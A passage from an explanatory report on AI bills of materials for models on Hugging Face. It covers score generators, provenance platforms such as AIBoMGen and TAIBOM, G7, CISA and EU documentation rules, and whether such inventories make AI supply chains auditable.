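| Energy consumption | 0.02% |
| Intended use, metrics, ethical considerations, information about training and three others | 0% |

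The zeros are probably due more to the generator than to the uploaders. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, found evaluation results or similar documentation for 15.9% of 456,545 Hugging Face models in June 2024, so it seems unlikely that none of 97,940 fairly popular models reported a metric. Some of the empty fields, such as `informationAboutTraining`, also appear to have SPDX names, although the generator writes CycloneDX files. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear.

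The list of fields omits the parent model and a hash of the weights. A company would need these two fields most in a recall, so even a perfect score on this scale wouldn't show that an AIBOM is useful in a recall.

### Filled in or true

The generator awards points for a field if it is present. Nearly every AIBOM had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. Erfan and colleagues compared 100 files by hand with the generator's score reports, which confirmed that they had copied the scores correctly but did not show whether the entries were true.

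False entries can raise a score. Judging by the category results, a missing licence lowers the score by 2.8 points before deductions. An uploader who labels a non-commercial model as Apache 2.0 gets those points, unlike one who leaves the field blank because the terms are unclear.

Unfilled templates may also inflate the results. Chakraborti and colleagues found that some software creates model cards with the standard headings and placeholder text such as "More information needed". After removing such text, they found real documentation of risks and limitations for only 2.2% of models. Templates might explain an odd result from Erfan and colleagues. Among models with both a dataset and a paper, 83.6% of those without a licence listed technical limitations, compared with 37.0% of those with one. Uploaders who skipped the licence seem unlikely to have been more careful about limitations, but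 an automatically generated card could easily have a limitations heading and no licence.

### Whether popular models do better

Erfan and colleagues don't report how scores vary with downloads. Their cut-off of 200 downloads excluded about 97% of the hub. It probably refers to recent downloads, because about 14% of models have at least 200 over their lifetime. Popular models seem to state a licence more often, although the evidence comes from two studies that used different tools and dates. In Erfan and colleagues' sample, 73.1% of models had a licence, whereas Stalnaker and colleagues found a machine-readable one for only 37.8% of all models in July 2024.

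Popularity is less closely linked to the documentation of risks and limitations. Chakraborti and colleagues analysed 7,092 models whose size and training data were known, adjusting for factors such as team size and the model's age. Models with more likes were somewhat more likely to document risks, but this association wasn't significant in a simpler version of the analysis. The number of apps built on a model made no clear difference. Among 789 models on a public leaderboard, the more accurate ones were less likely to document risks, and the odds fell by 53% for each standard deviation increase in accuracy. Users therefore can't rely on popularity or good test results instead of reading a model's card.

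The 269 packages that tied for the highest AIBOM score came mainly from well-known model families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Many were quantized copies in the GGUF format. Anyone who republishes a well-documented model can also copy its documentation, so a high score doesn't show that the copy is faithful to the original.

### AIBoMGen: a record made during training

Vandendriessche and colleagues built a prototype platform, AIBoMGen, that trains a model and writes the AIBOM itself. The idea is that the platform acts as a neutral observer, so nobody has to rely on the developer's account. A job proceeds as follows:

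1. The developer submits a model, a dataset and training settings. The platform accepts no other code and gives the developer no direct access to the training machine.
2. A worker program downloads the files and trains the model in an isolated container.
3. The worker records the settings, the software environment and the computing resources used.
4. After training, it computes SHA-256 hashes of the inputs and outputs, including the dataset, the finished model, the metrics and the logs.
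5. It puts the hashes in a record that follows in-toto, a framework for documenting each step of a software supply chain, and signs the record.
6. It writes a CycloneDX AIBOM that refers to this record, signs it too and stores everything.

Anyone with the platform's public key can then check the signatures and compare a file with its recorded hash. A separate scanner looks for known vulnerabilities in the training software and adds a summary to the AIBOM.

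In their abstract, Vandendriessche and colleagues state that AIBoMGen reliably detects unauthorised changes to all artifacts. They support this with an analysis of possible attacks, but report no trials in which they altered files and counted how many changes the platform caught. The claim is credible for files altered after signing, but it doesn't extend to a dataset poisoned before submission. An attacker who broke out of the container or stole the signing key could also produce false records that pass every check.

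Creating the AIBOM took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds per job, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. That is about 3% of the shortest job and 0.2% of the longest. The timing tests used small jobs on a single computer and varied only the length of training. Hashing takes longer for larger files, but at 1 GB per second a 56 GB model would take about a minute.

The platform's restrictions on developers are a bigger drawback than the time it adds. The prototype supports only classification and regression on tables and images, using TensorFlow, and developers can't run their own training scripts. It could not have produced most of the language models on Hugging Face. Allowing arbitrary scripts would let developers falsify the record, so Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest adding the kind of protected hardware that Atlas uses. They also leave linking a model's AIBOM to its parent's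 for future work. For now, the platform can prove which parent file a developer supplied but not how it was made.

### Two wider designs

Safronov and colleagues' TAIBOM (Trusted AI Bill of Materials) covers more of a model's life cycle. Each dataset, program and set of weights is a separate object with its own hash, version and signature, and signed links record how each object was derived from others. Training datasets form a data pack. A trained system combines the pack with the training code and produces the weights. An inference system, which users run, combines the model's configuration with the code that runs it.

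These links are useful when someone discovers a problem late. If a training library has a security flaw, an auditor can trace it to the training code and then to every model trained with that code. Safronov and colleagues also present TAIBOM as a way to detect poisoned data, but it too would miss data poisoned before it was signed. For very large datasets, they suggest hashing a sample, which could easily miss a few altered records. They acknowledge that "trusted" doesn't mean secure, and that they still need a way to withdraw trust from a component later found to be compromised.

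The TAIBOM paper compares TAIBOM with model cards, CycloneDX and SPDX without running experiments. One of its criticisms is that the existing formats don't link components cryptographically. AIBoMGen does much of this in a CycloneDX file, so the problem may lie more in how people use CycloneDX than in the format itself.

Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, focus on documenting model runs in trusted research environments, which are secure systems for analysing sensitive data such as health records. Software agents record the model and its computing environment before, during and after each run. Their method adds fields to CycloneDX for the model's hash, the source of its training data, the hardware and precision used, the container, the privacy method and a hash of the results. It also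 looks up each software component in public vulnerability databases.

Radanliev and colleagues' agents matched 6,520 components from 17 projects to 181 known vulnerabilities. In a comparison with other scanners, 96.2% of the matches were correct and the system found 91.4% of the vulnerabilities. Analysts needed 41 minutes per check instead of 110. Most of the testing used controlled or replayed runs, and the vulnerabilities were in the surrounding software, not in the models' weights. The published template gives a model's type as `ai-model`, whereas CycloneDX uses `machine-learning-model`. The team's checking script accepts any text in that field, but a stricter one would probably reject the file.

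| | AIBoMGen | TAIBOM | Radanliev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Training | Data, training and use | Each run of a model |
| Who makes the record | The training platform | The signer of each component | Agents in the research system |
| What users have to trust | The platform and its key | Data providers and signers | The research system and its agents |
| Evidence so far | Timing and storage tests, attack analysis | Comparison of features | Mostly controlled or replayed runs |

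### What governments ask for

In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries agreed on what an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) should contain. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) lists 50 elements in seven groups: the AIBOM itself, the whole AI system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security, and performance indicators. It states that none are mandatory. The French agency ANSSI's notice, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), adds that the G7 document will probably change as AI develops.

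The 13 elements for models include a version, a licence, a hash of the weights or model file, and an identifier that can be a commit hash. Lineage has no element of its own, but under the guidance a model's description can include it, and a separate element for dependencies can record that one component largely derives from another. Another element records the stage at which someone made the inventory, so a reader could tell whether it dates from training or afterwards.

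CISA and its partners updated their guidance on bills of materials for all software on 29 July 2026, replacing a US document from 2021. The guidance covers AI software but creates no new requirements. Authors should state whether missing information is unknown to them or deliberately withheld, and should correct errors promptly. The G7 list suits models better for two reasons. CISA lets authors leave out files that aren't code, and some may take that to include weights. CISA also wants a single producer for each component, whereas the G7 group allows several, such as the companies that did the original training and the fine-tuning.

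European law has more force. CISA notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. *SBOMs Under Pressure* (Trent, 2026) gives the dates below.

| Text | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| G7 elements for AI | May 2026 | Voluntary |
| CISA's elements for all software | 29 July 2026 | Voluntary |
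| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Since 11 September 2026 | Binding |
| Cyber Resilience Act: most other duties, including technical documentation | From 11 December 2027 | Binding |

The EU's AI Act also imposes documentation duties. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes them as binding once in effect and suggests that the G7 guidance could help companies meet some of them. But Chakraborti and colleagues write that lawmakers have largely exempted open-source AI from strict evaluation and reporting rules. Many people who upload models to open hubs may therefore have no legal duty to document them, while companies that build products on those models do have duties.

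### Can an inventory make a supply chain auditable?

Supporters of AIBOMs argue that auditors can't check a supply chain until the claims about it are in a form they can compare. A company with 200 products could search all its inventories for one hash in seconds, or have software compare each model's licence with its parent's. With model cards, someone would have to read 200 pages written in different ways. An inventory also names the party that made it, so that party has to answer for mistakes. The G7 group doesn't claim that AIBOMs are enough, and recommends connecting them to vulnerability scanners and security warnings.

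The main objection to AIBOMs is that, for existing models, most can only repeat what uploaders wrote. Vandendriessche and colleagues call model cards self-declared statements, and copying a statement into CycloneDX doesn't verify it. The copy may even be misleading, because a false licence in a standard format, perhaps with a valid signature, looks as if somebody has checked it.

Finding a flagged model in an AIBOM copied from model cards is a good reason to investigate a product, but failing to find one is a poor reason to clear it. CISA writes that recipients should be able to conclude that a new vulnerability doesn't affect them if the vulnerable component isn't in the inventory. That can work for ordinary software, where the build tool records what it included, but model cards can leave out a model's parent. Chen and colleagues' audit showed that many models with no declared parent actually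 have one. An AIBOM copied from such a model's card would list no parent, so a company searching for a flagged parent would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

Generators could reduce this problem with little effort by writing "unknown" when the parent field is empty, in line with CISA's advice. They could also mark each field as observed, declared or predicted by software. The G7 element for when someone made the inventory doesn't provide this information because it applies to the whole document, and even an AIBOM recorded during training contains a licence that a person typed in. If each field were marked, an auditor could rely on the observed hashes, ask the uploader about the declared licence, and avoid treating a prediction from a tool like SemFin as permission to use the model.
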